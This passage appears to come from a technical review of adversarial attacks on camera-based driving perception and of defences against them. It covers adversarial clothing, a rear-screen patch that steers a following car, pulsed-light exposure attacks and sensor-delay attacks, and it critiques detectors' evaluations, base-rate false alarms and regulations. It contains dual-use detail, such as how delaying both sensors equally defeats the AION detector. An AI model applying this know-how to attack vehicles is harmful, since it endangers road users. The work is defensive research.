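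A tracker combines boxes from successive frames, whereas many newer object detectors combine features before they draw any boxes. Detectors that use several cameras often arrange these features on a map of the ground around the car, called a bird's-eye view. The detector shifts the earlier map to allow for the car's own movement, then merges it with the new one. Moving objects still end up in slightly different places on the two maps, which *OnlineBEV* (2025) tries to correct with a further alignment step.

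There are two common designs. If $B_t$ stands for the features of frame $t$ and $F_t$ for the merged features, they are

$$\text{fixed window:}\quad F_t=C(B_t,B_{t-1},\dots,B_{t-N+1})\qquad\qquad \text{recurrent:}\quad F_t=U(B_t,F_{t-1})$$

where $C$ and $U$ are learned functions. A fixed window drops each frame completely after $N$ steps. A recurrent network keeps one running summary, in which the influence of a frame fades gradually.

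If a recurrent network averaged the new features with the old summary at each frame, a pattern that appears in only one frame would make up 50% of the summary after that frame, 25% after the next, and 12.5% after the third. A sticker that appears in every frame would make up 97% of the summary after five frames. Real networks learn more complicated updates, but the same reasoning suggests that fusion dilutes a brief disturbance much more than a steady one.

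Xie and Li (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, found that additional benign frames can effectively mitigate attacks. *AdvMTO* (2026) kept the current image of an adversarial object the same and found that the detector's score for the object fell further when the object already carried the pattern in earlier frames than when those frames were clean. Defenders normally face this worse case with a printed patch, because the patch is there from the moment the object comes into view.

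In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) had already tested a network that takes four frames, half a second apart, and detects the objects in the last one. They optimised a single pattern to work in every scene. On nuScenes, a digital patch covering about 1% of the image cut the average precision for cars from 73.2 to 6.2. Faint noise over the whole image, limited to 5 levels out of 255, cut it to 9.0.

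The team also attacked only some of the four frames, using stronger noise on KITTI. The score fell from 74.8 to between 58.5 and 2.7, depending on which frames they attacked. Attacking the oldest frame alone did the least damage. The frames just before the current one mattered most, and attacking the current frame alone was much less effective than attacking those frames as well. An attacker can therefore influence what the network detects now through images the camera recorded a second ago.

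Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude that a longer history makes the network more robust and more accurate, but their figures support only the claim about accuracy. The score without an attack was 73.2 with four frames, 63.1 with three and 52.2 with two. They give no scores under attack for the shorter histories.

### Clothing patterns against a temporal detector

A newer test seems more favourable to fusion. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, designed clothing that hides pedestrians from cameras mounted high above a road. Like the *MotionPatch* clothing, they optimised it for long unbroken runs of misses. They then tried it and several earlier patterns on Sparse4D-v3, a three-dimensional object detector that fuses features over time, using a small subset of nuScenes. The table also gives the results for YOLOv2, which processes single images, and for NAPGuard, the object detector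 trained to find patches:

| Pattern | Missed by YOLOv2 | Missed by Sparse4D-v3 | NAPGuard alarms in 525 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain grey for YOLOv2) | 13.3% | 36.0% | – |
| T-SEA | 46.3% | 36.2% | 378 |
| AdvReal | 54.1% | 36.2% | 352 |
| AdvTshirt | 50.5% | 64.6% | 24 |
| NatPatch | 69.1% | 57.8% | 5 |
| AdvSerial | 89.7% | 65.8% | 1 |

T-SEA and AdvReal had almost no effect on Sparse4D-v3. Huang and colleagues explain that these patterns fool a detector inconsistently from frame to frame, so temporal fusion filters them out.

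The table gives reason to doubt this explanation, though it may be right. AdvTshirt is about as strong as T-SEA and AdvReal against single images and wasn't designed for continuity, yet it did almost as well as AdvSerial. The YOLOv2 comparison used patterns optimised on YOLOv2, a very different network from Sparse4D-v3, and some patterns may transfer better than others. Testing Sparse4D-v3 with its memory switched off would have distinguished between the two explanations.

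Sparse4D-v3 missed 65.8% of the people under attack, but it also missed 36.0% without any attack. If it missed those same people under attack, AdvSerial hid about 47% of the people Sparse4D-v3 would otherwise have found. That is still a serious failure, and the attackers had not optimised the clothing against this model.

NAPGuard raised only one alarm in 525 photographs, so a majority vote would have almost no alarms to count. Huang and colleagues attribute this result to the pattern's smoothness. NAPGuard was trained on other kinds of patch, so retraining might help, as it did in tests by Zheng and colleagues.

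The effect on tracking depended on the tracker's method. DeepSORT and ByteTrack link boxes from an object detector, and the longest gap in their tracks grew from 10 frames to 74 for DeepSORT and from 8 to 47 for ByteTrack. QDTrack also compares the appearance of objects over time, and its longest gap stayed at 13 frames. SiamRPN++ needs no object detector but, like the drone trackers in *FlyTrap*, it needs a starting image, which must show the person to follow. Its longest gap grew only from 6 frames to 8.

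Real movement weakened the attack. In filmed tests, YOLOv5 detected a person wearing the printed clothes in 8.7% of cases when standing and 35.6% when walking, compared with 100% in ordinary clothes. A tracker with a long reserved age would probably maintain the walking person's track.

### A screen that steers the car behind

In *ControlLoc*, the monitor on the back of a car needed only a few attacking frames to move a track. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents JackZebra, an attack that continues for a whole journey.

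The attacker drives ahead of the victim with a display on the back of the attacker's vehicle. The display shows patches from a small prepared set, each of which makes the victim's driving network steer in a particular direction. A rear-facing camera measures how the victim responds, and software selects the next patch to correct any deviation from the attacker's route. The attacker needs no access to the victim's outputs while driving, though the main tests assumed access to the victim's network beforehand.

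In CARLA, the attack diverted each of two driving models, SimLingo and TCP, on 34 of 39 routes. A diversion counted as successful if the car came within about 6 metres of the attacker's chosen destination. The attack succeeded less often on longer routes, with 25 of 26 runs successful across the two models when there was one junction and 20 of 26 when there were three. The follower steered in the intended direction after only about three quarters of the patch changes, so continual correction evidently matters.

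Sun and colleagues report no control simulations with a blank screen or an ordinary advertisement. A driving network may tend to follow the vehicle ahead even when that vehicle carries no patch, so some of the 34 diversions might have happened without one.

The physical test is better on this point, although it was much smaller. A model car programmed to go straight followed a second model car, which had a phone screen on its back, through two indoor courses. Without a patch, the following car's average steering angle was within 1.4 degrees of straight. On the first course, a patch meant to steer it left produced an average of 20.5 degrees to the left, and one meant to steer it right produced 13.1 degrees to the right. On the second course, a patch meant to steer it right produced an average of 10.0 degrees to the right. These runs show that patches can control steering, but not that they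 can divert a full-sized car in traffic.

Sun and colleagues did not test JackZebra against any temporal check. The only defence they tried was a filter that smooths sharp detail in each image separately. On routes with one junction, the filter reduced the attack's successes from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. In the four additional failures, the car still completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route.

Several of the checks described earlier would probably miss the attack. PercepGuard checks for wrong labels, but the vehicle ahead is correctly labeled as a vehicle. The method by Han and colleagues checks for irregular driving, but the diverted cars braked hard less often than cars driving the same routes normally, and changed steering direction about as often. A check that reacts to changes in the displayed picture could raise an alarm for every ordinary advertising screen.

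Checking the car's position against its planned route is a more promising way to detect the attack. JackZebra does not falsify the car's satellite position, so navigation software can detect that the car has gone straight where it should have turned left. Most navigation software then plans a new route without alerting anyone. A simple defence would count such deviations and alert somebody after two or three in a row behind the same vehicle, though nobody has tested this and roadworks would cause false alarms.

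### Light pulses and merged exposures

Many cameras build a single frame from a short sequence of exposures of different lengths, merging them to keep detail in both the dark and the bright parts of the scene. Merging assumes that the light stays the same throughout the sequence. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption with a pulsed light that reaches some exposures more than others.

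The attack's effect varied widely across the eight camera platforms tested. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than with a steady light of the same strength. Several other cameras produced brighter images. Images from one camera that does not merge exposures also darkened at times, though rarely by as much as 80%, so merging does not explain the whole effect. In simulation, the attack was strong only at night and at short range.

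The team also aimed the light at the camera of a parked car running openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of the frames, and the display stopped showing a planned or blocked path. The test did not establish that the software failed to detect the cone.

Checks that compare finished frames could detect a sudden blackout, a kind of change that EVENT's image prediction handles well. But they cannot recover the lost scene, because the camera has already merged the exposures. Domeke and colleagues propose comparing the exposures before merging them and leaving out any that does not fit. Their program found the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes and rejected no clean ones. The median error in brightness fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. However, the simulated attack always corrupted the same one of three exposures,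 and the prototype took 109 milliseconds per image, longer than three frames last at 30 frames per second.

An older attack, from *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2021), exploits the camera's rolling shutter. It uses flickering light that looks steady to people but leaves stripes in the image. The attack produced the attacker's chosen label in up to 84% of cases.

### Old data with new timestamps

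Cars that combine a camera with lidar must match each image to a laser scan from the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, by Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, describes an attack called DejaVu that delays one sensor's data so that the software combines genuine readings from different moments. The attack is digital and requires access to the network inside the vehicle.

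Delaying the lidar by one frame cut the MVXNet detector's average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7, while delaying the camera had almost no effect. A tracking network was more sensitive to camera delays, and its accuracy score fell by 73% when the camera was three frames late. In a simulation with Autoware, DejaVu caused collisions and made the vehicle brake for objects that were not there.

The drop to 9.7 probably exaggerates how much the detector missed. The recordings have about ten frames per second, so a car driving at 10 metres per second moves 1 metre between frames. If the detector places a parked car 4 metres long 1 metre out of position, its box overlaps the true one by 0.6. The usual KITTI test requires 0.7 for cars and would count this as a miss. A 1-metre error can matter when a car is braking, but the detector has still noticed the obstacle.

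The same team then developed AION, an attack detector presented in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026). AION converts each camera image and each lidar scan into a list of 256 numbers. It is trained to make the lists for an image and a scan similar if the two were recorded at the same moment, and less similar the further apart they were recorded. It then finds the best match between recent images and recent scans using dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two series that run at different speeds. It raises an alarm if images no longer fit the scans with the same timestamps.

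A simplified version of this idea adds up only the similarities of pairs with the same timestamp. It can reveal a delay in one sensor but misses an equal delay in both. Suppose a pair from the same moment scores 0.95 and a pair one frame apart scores 0.60. Three correct pairs total 2.85. If the camera is one frame late, the total drops to 1.80. If the camera and the lidar are both one frame late, the total is again 2.85, although the car is using old data.

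AION's results follow this pattern. With one sensor delayed, its AUC averaged 95% over seven kinds of delay on KITTI and nuScenes. With both sensors delayed in the same constant way, the AUC was 13% on KITTI and 10% on nuScenes. When the attack reversed the order of both streams, the AUC was about 52% on KITTI and 51% on nuScenes, no better than guessing. Over all seven kinds of delay, the AUC for attacks on both sensors averaged 75%. The paper's summary gives an average of 92% because it leaves out the constant delay and the reversed order.

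An AUC of 10% means that attacked sequences usually look more normal to the detector than clean ones. A defender could not simply flag the most normal-looking sequences instead, because a car waiting at a red light also records nearly identical images and scans for several seconds. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding motion sensors. A reading that the wheels are turning would then contradict unchanging camera and lidar data, unless the attacker also falsified the wheel speed.

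### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

AION is an example of why a detection rate should come with a description of the attacker. An attacker who knows that AION compares two sensors with each other can defeat it without a better optimiser.

For a patch, the corresponding test attacks the perception model and the attack detector together. In general terms, the tester looks for

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_{v\sim V}\big[L_{\text{model}}(v,\delta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{check}}(v,\delta)\big]$$

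Here $\delta$ is the pattern, and $\mathcal P$ contains only patterns that an attacker could print, show or project. Each $v$ is the image sequence from a whole approach. $L_{\text{model}}$ is low if the model produces the output the attacker wants, and $L_{\text{check}}$ is low if the attack detector raises no alarm. The tester tries several values of the weight $\lambda$, since an attacker would choose the best one.

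The result to report is the share of all attempts that reach the goal without an alarm. Some invented numbers show why:

| | Attacker unaware of the check | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reach the goal | 80% | 40% |
| Share of those that the check detects | 95% | 50% |
| Attempts that reach the goal undetected | 4% | 20% |

A study that tested only the first attacker would report a detection rate of 95%, which applies to attackers who do not know about the check. The second attacker gets through five times as often. The check is still useful because evading it halved the attack's success, but neither the 95% nor the 50% shows this by itself. Real checks differ in how much their detection rates fall against adaptive attacks. PercepGuard still detected 85.7% of these attacks with its largest patch, while VOGUES detected only 10% in its projector simulation.

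Testers also have to try more than one kind of attack. Pavlitskaya and colleagues retrained their four-frame network on noisy images. It then scored 71.9 on nuScenes against newly optimised noise of the same strength, almost as high as without an attack, but a new patch cut the score to 3.5. Training on patches instead kept the score at 61.9 against new patches but left the network weak against noise.

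A test on image sequences can also underestimate the attacker if it treats the network's memory as fixed. *AdvMTO* suppressed the object more strongly when it optimised the pattern's effect through both the memory and the current frame, rather than the current frame alone. An adaptive test of a temporal defence should therefore let the pattern influence every frame that the defence uses.

The physical limits on a test attack have to be realistic, neither too loose nor too strict. If the tester may change any pixel by any amount, almost every defence fails, sometimes against attacks that nobody could build. If the tester uses a small monitor or a weak projector, a defence may succeed only because the equipment was inadequate. The fairest choice is the strongest equipment that a plausible attacker could afford and use unnoticed, with its size, brightness and distance stated alongside the result.

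## False alarms, reaction time and what the vehicle does after an alarm

A detection rate, even one measured against the strongest plausible attacker, does not show whether an alarm would help a car, because most alarms may be false and a correct one may come too late for the car to act.

Man and colleagues summarise PercepGuard's results as a 5% false positive rate and a 99% detection rate against adaptive attackers. The two figures come from different tests, but both are typical of good published results, so it is reasonable to use them together in a calculation.

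### Why nearly every alarm would be false

Assume that one track in a million belongs to an attacked object. In a million tracks, the check then flags the attacked one 99% of the time, along with about 50,000 clean ones. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tracks under attack, $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ is the false positive rate. Here the result is about 0.00002, or one real alarm in 50,000.

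Nobody knows how common attacks will be, but one attack per million objects is not an especially low guess. The part of BDD100K that Man and colleagues used has 130,000 objects in 1,600 videos of 40 seconds each, or about two new objects per second. At that rate, a car would meet a million objects in 137 hours, so somebody who drives for an hour a day would come across an attack every four or five months. If the 5% false alarm rate held for all these objects, the same driver would get a false alarm about every ten seconds of driving.

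For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million. This collection is far too small to confirm such a rate, because even a check that raised no false alarms on its 130,000 objects could have a true rate of one in 43,000.

Waiting for several alarms in a row would solve most of the problem if the errors were independent. The middle column of the table assumes independence. The last column assumes that a check that wrongly flags a clean object has an 80% chance of doing so again at the next attempt. Both columns assume a 99% chance of catching an attack at each attempt.

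| Alarms required in a row | Share of real alarms, independent errors | Share of real alarms, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 5 | 3 in 4 | 1 in 22,000 |

The 80% is invented, but PercepGuard's errors probably do repeat in consecutive frames. It carries its summary of a track from each frame to the next, so its sixth decision depends largely on the same boxes as its fifth. Adding a check that uses different evidence should help more than repeating the first one, provided the two don't fail in the same scenes. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, for example, fog spoiled both the keypoints and the boxes.

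Even when attacks are rare, an alarm can justify a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. If one alarm in 50,000 is real, a response is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 50,000 times as much harm in a real attack as it causes after a false alarm. Checking a second sensor's data might meet that condition, but hard braking in traffic almost certainly would not.

### How many frames the car can afford

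At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 2.3 metres in five frames at 30 frames per second, and 13.9 metres in 30 frames. PercepGuard's five frames came from videos with five frames per second, so its window would last one second, and the car would also travel 13.9 metres in that time.

Computing time adds less delay. PhySense, Yu and colleagues' check of size, texture, behaviour and interactions, takes 37 milliseconds on average, during which the car travels half a metre. Its steps would take about 70 milliseconds if run one after another, including 36.5 for texture analysis. The team shortened this by running some steps in parallel and starting on new frames before finishing old ones. They measured these times on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so a car's computer might be slower.

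Braking needs the most room. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs 16.1 metres to stop under a firm deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The total distance is 18.9 metres with a five-frame check and 30.5 metres with a 30-frame check.

The distance at which the camera's software can read a sign varies a lot. YOLOv2 found no clean stop signs beyond about 20 metres in the roadside tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, while the false signs by Ma and colleagues worked from 30. If the software can read the sign from distance $D$, the longest affordable window, in frames, is

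$$n_{\max}=r\left(\frac{D}{v}-\frac{v}{2a}-c\right)$$

where $r$ is the frame rate, $v$ the car's speed, $a$ its deceleration and $c$ the computing time. With the values above, this gives:

| Speed | Readable from 20 m | Readable from 30 m | Readable from 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 25 frames | 52 frames | 133 frames |
| 50 km/h | 7 frames | 28 frames | 93 frames |
| 60 km/h | None | 11 frames | 65 frames |
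| 80 km/h | None | None | 24 frames |

These limits are optimistic because they leave out the time the tracker needs to confirm the sign and the brakes need to take hold. Gentler braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared, would allow only two frames at 50 kilometres per hour and a distance of 30 metres.

A longer window of frames reduces errors from blur and glare, but leaves the car less distance to stop. The extra frames may also add little, because if the car starts checking as soon as it can see the sign, the first frames show the sign at its smallest, when both the label and the check are least reliable. Waiting for better frames also leaves less room to stop. One option is to use two windows, so that a few suspicious frames trigger a mild, reversible response and only a longer run triggers a stronger one.

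### Choosing a response

Ignoring the flagged object is the most dangerous choice, because it may be a real pedestrian flagged by mistake. An attacker could also print a pattern that sets off the alarm, so that the car ignores a real object as it would in a hiding attack. Man and colleagues recommend sending the planner a warning about an anomaly rather than an instruction to ignore the object.

*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* proposes replacing a flagged object's label with the class that best matches its motion, so the vehicle still plans around the object. This makes some false alarms harmless, because a car that was not attacked keeps its label if its motion is most like a car's. Pedestrians and cyclists are at greater risk of being relabelled wrongly, since PercepGuard often mistook their tracks for those of vehicles.

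Attackers can also target the replacement label. Yu and colleagues used a program to search for patterns that would make PhySense give the same wrong label as the object detector. Of the patterns aimed at its texture and behaviour analysis, 12% got past PhySense at least once, as did 7% of those aimed at its final output. A third group was designed to exploit the shortcut PhySense takes when it keeps labels from earlier frames, and none of these patterns worked. Most patterns fooled both PhySense and the detector at some point, but rarely with the same wrong label for long. Yu and colleagues add that an attacker with much more computing time could do better.

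Another sensor or a map can resolve only some doubts. Lidar can confirm that something solid is in the road, but it can't read "Stop" on a sign. A map can list a permanent stop sign, but probably not one that road workers put up this morning. These sources can also be wrong. PhySense's accuracy was 85.6% when Yu and colleagues gave it boxes from Apollo's lidar software, because that software missed some objects even without an attack.

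Slowing down gently gives the other checks more time. Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour starts to slow at 2 metres per second squared as soon as one frame looks suspicious, and brakes firmly if the suspicion lasts for 30 frames. It stops after about 25 metres instead of 30.5, so it can now stop before a sign that becomes readable at 30 metres. But with a false alarm every ten seconds, the car would be slowing down a tenth of the time. It would have to slow only for objects that matter to its next move, such as a sign at the junction ahead.

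Stopping outright after an alarm can give the attacker what they wanted. Suppose a patch makes the detector label the car ahead "person" so that the car behind brakes hard. If that car also brakes hard after an alarm, the attack succeeds whether or not the check detects the patch. The attack also becomes easier, because the pattern only has to disturb the bounding boxes enough to cause an alarm, rather than produce a particular label.

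Handing control to a person works only if that person is ready to drive. If a driver needs three seconds to look up and understand the situation, the car covers 42 metres at 50 kilometres per hour, which is more than the distance from which the sign was readable in the example. Drivers would also soon stop paying attention to a warning that is nearly always false. Man and colleagues suggest that a driver could deal with the two attacks PercepGuard missed on the road, which is more plausible because both happened at walking pace.

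### Does an alarm make the drive safer?

Yu and colleagues measured how running PhySense affects a car's path, but not how an alarm affects it. A simulated car followed a set route with and without PhySense running. The two paths differed by an average of 2.66 centimetres along one axis and 2.51 along the other, which Yu and colleagues call the "control deviation" on the project's website.

The result is reassuring about the computing delay but is not evidence about the vehicle's response to an alarm. A car following a known path also doesn't need to react quickly, so a pedestrian stepping into the road would have been a harder test of the 37-millisecond delay.

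The best-known methods that check labels against motion have not been tested in a closed loop, where an alarm changes the driving and the new driving changes what the camera records next. In PercepGuard's road trials, people drove both vehicles and the team analysed the video afterwards. Yu and colleagues also ran PhySense after the drive, on recordings copied from their Tesla. Liu, Nie and colleagues, who developed the 2026 label-replacement method, leave closer integration with driving software to future work. Chen and colleagues' road test did not connect the alarm to the driving software either.

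A useful test would send a car along the same routes with and without attacks, and with and without the defence. Comparing collisions on the attacked routes would show how many the defence prevents. Needless stops on the clean routes matter as much because attacks are rare.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

A false positive rate means little unless the reader knows whether it counts frames or tracks. If a check wrongly flags 2% of clean frames and its errors are independent, 45% of clean 30-frame tracks will contain at least one false alarm. If the errors always affect either every frame of a track or none, only 2% of those tracks will. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how the errors cluster, which few papers report.

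Teams also define success differently. Yu and colleagues count an attack as detected whenever PhySense's label differs from the object detector's wrong label. Under that rule, choosing one of their five classes at random would detect 80% of attacks, but it would also flag 80% of clean objects. Liu and colleagues count an attack as missed if its label is still wrong after the defence runs, so the corrected and missed shares should add up to 100%. Under the adaptive attack on the energy score, they report 72.4% corrected and 16.9% missed, which leaves 10.7% unexplained.

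The term "large patch" has no fixed meaning. The largest patch in the PercepGuard tests covered 2% of the image. Yu and colleagues used a large patch that filled 15% of a square mask in two of their attacks, and Liu and colleagues used one 100 pixels wide.

PercepGuard's false positive rate was 5% when its developers, Man and colleagues, tested it, and about 23% in tests by two teams with rival methods. Training may help explain the difference. Man and colleagues trained PercepGuard on ordinary labelled tracks. Yu and colleagues say the training in their test taught it to associate boxes distorted by attacks with vehicles, which biased it towards that class. The two rates may both be correct, but they come from differently trained versions of the same network.

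Most of these tests also simulated the patch, which can make the attack seem more effective than it is. In physical road tests, Yu and colleagues found that screens and projections often failed outdoors in daylight, so they tested those attacks mainly in garages and on evening roads.

### Data for a common test

BDD100K, nuScenes and KITTI are public collections of ordinary driving recordings, and most of the label-checking methods use at least one of them. The collections contain no physical attacks, so each team adds its own, with its own patches and its own rules about which attempts count.

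Public collections of attacks mostly contain single images. AdvNet has photographs of clean and stickered road signs, and Zheng and colleagues released 94,000 photographs with patches pasted into them. Either could serve as a common test for detectors that check single frames, but not for detectors that need to follow an object across frames.

Code is easier to find. Man and colleagues published the source code of PercepGuard. Yu and colleagues archived PhySense's code in October 2024 and also offer trained models and their labels for 13,857 examples of road users' behaviour. Liu and colleagues will send their code on request. Researchers could therefore run at least two of the methods on the same attacked recordings.

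The simulated datasets that accompany PercepGuard and PhySense run at five frames per second, as do the BDD100K tracking videos, so researchers cannot use them to test a window of five frames at 30 frames per second. A better dataset would contain full-rate recordings of printed, displayed and projected attacks, and many more clean drives. If teams also published their check's score for each frame, others could calculate the rates per frame, track or drive.

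### What regulations and standards require

*UN Regulation No. 155* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2025) sets the cyber security requirements for approving new types of vehicle. A manufacturer must assess a list of threats "as well as any other relevant risk", take proportionate measures against the risks it finds, and test those measures before approval. It must also equip the vehicle type to detect and prevent cyber-attacks. The regulation sets no detection rate, false alarm rate or reaction time.

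Two of the listed threats concern sensors: interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The matching countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not address a sticker on a road sign. For falsified vehicle data, the regulation recommends comparing data from different sources, which is more relevant here.

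The text mentions neither camera images nor road signs. The phrase "any other relevant risk" seems broad enough to include a sign altered with stickers, but the regulation doesn't specify whether it does.

The standards leave a similar gap. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, last updated in May 2026, closely links the regulation to ISO 21434, the standard for cyber security in road vehicles. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) covers hazards from functions that are badly specified or don't perform well enough, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. It would therefore apply to a car that misreads a dirty sign, but might not apply if someone had deliberately altered the sign.

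ISO (2024) also published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. The official abstract does not mention attacks. ISO decided in February 2026 that the document should be revised.

The UNECE regulation requires manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles after registration, to be able to find attacks in vehicle data and logs, and to report the results at least once a year. A manufacturer could use these logs to identify false alarms by comparing alarms from different cars at the same place. If 20 cars pass a clean stop sign, a check with a 5% false positive rate should flag it about once, whereas an attacked sign should trigger an alarm in nearly every car. A clean sign with an odd background might also trigger alarms in all of them, but one person could go and look at it.
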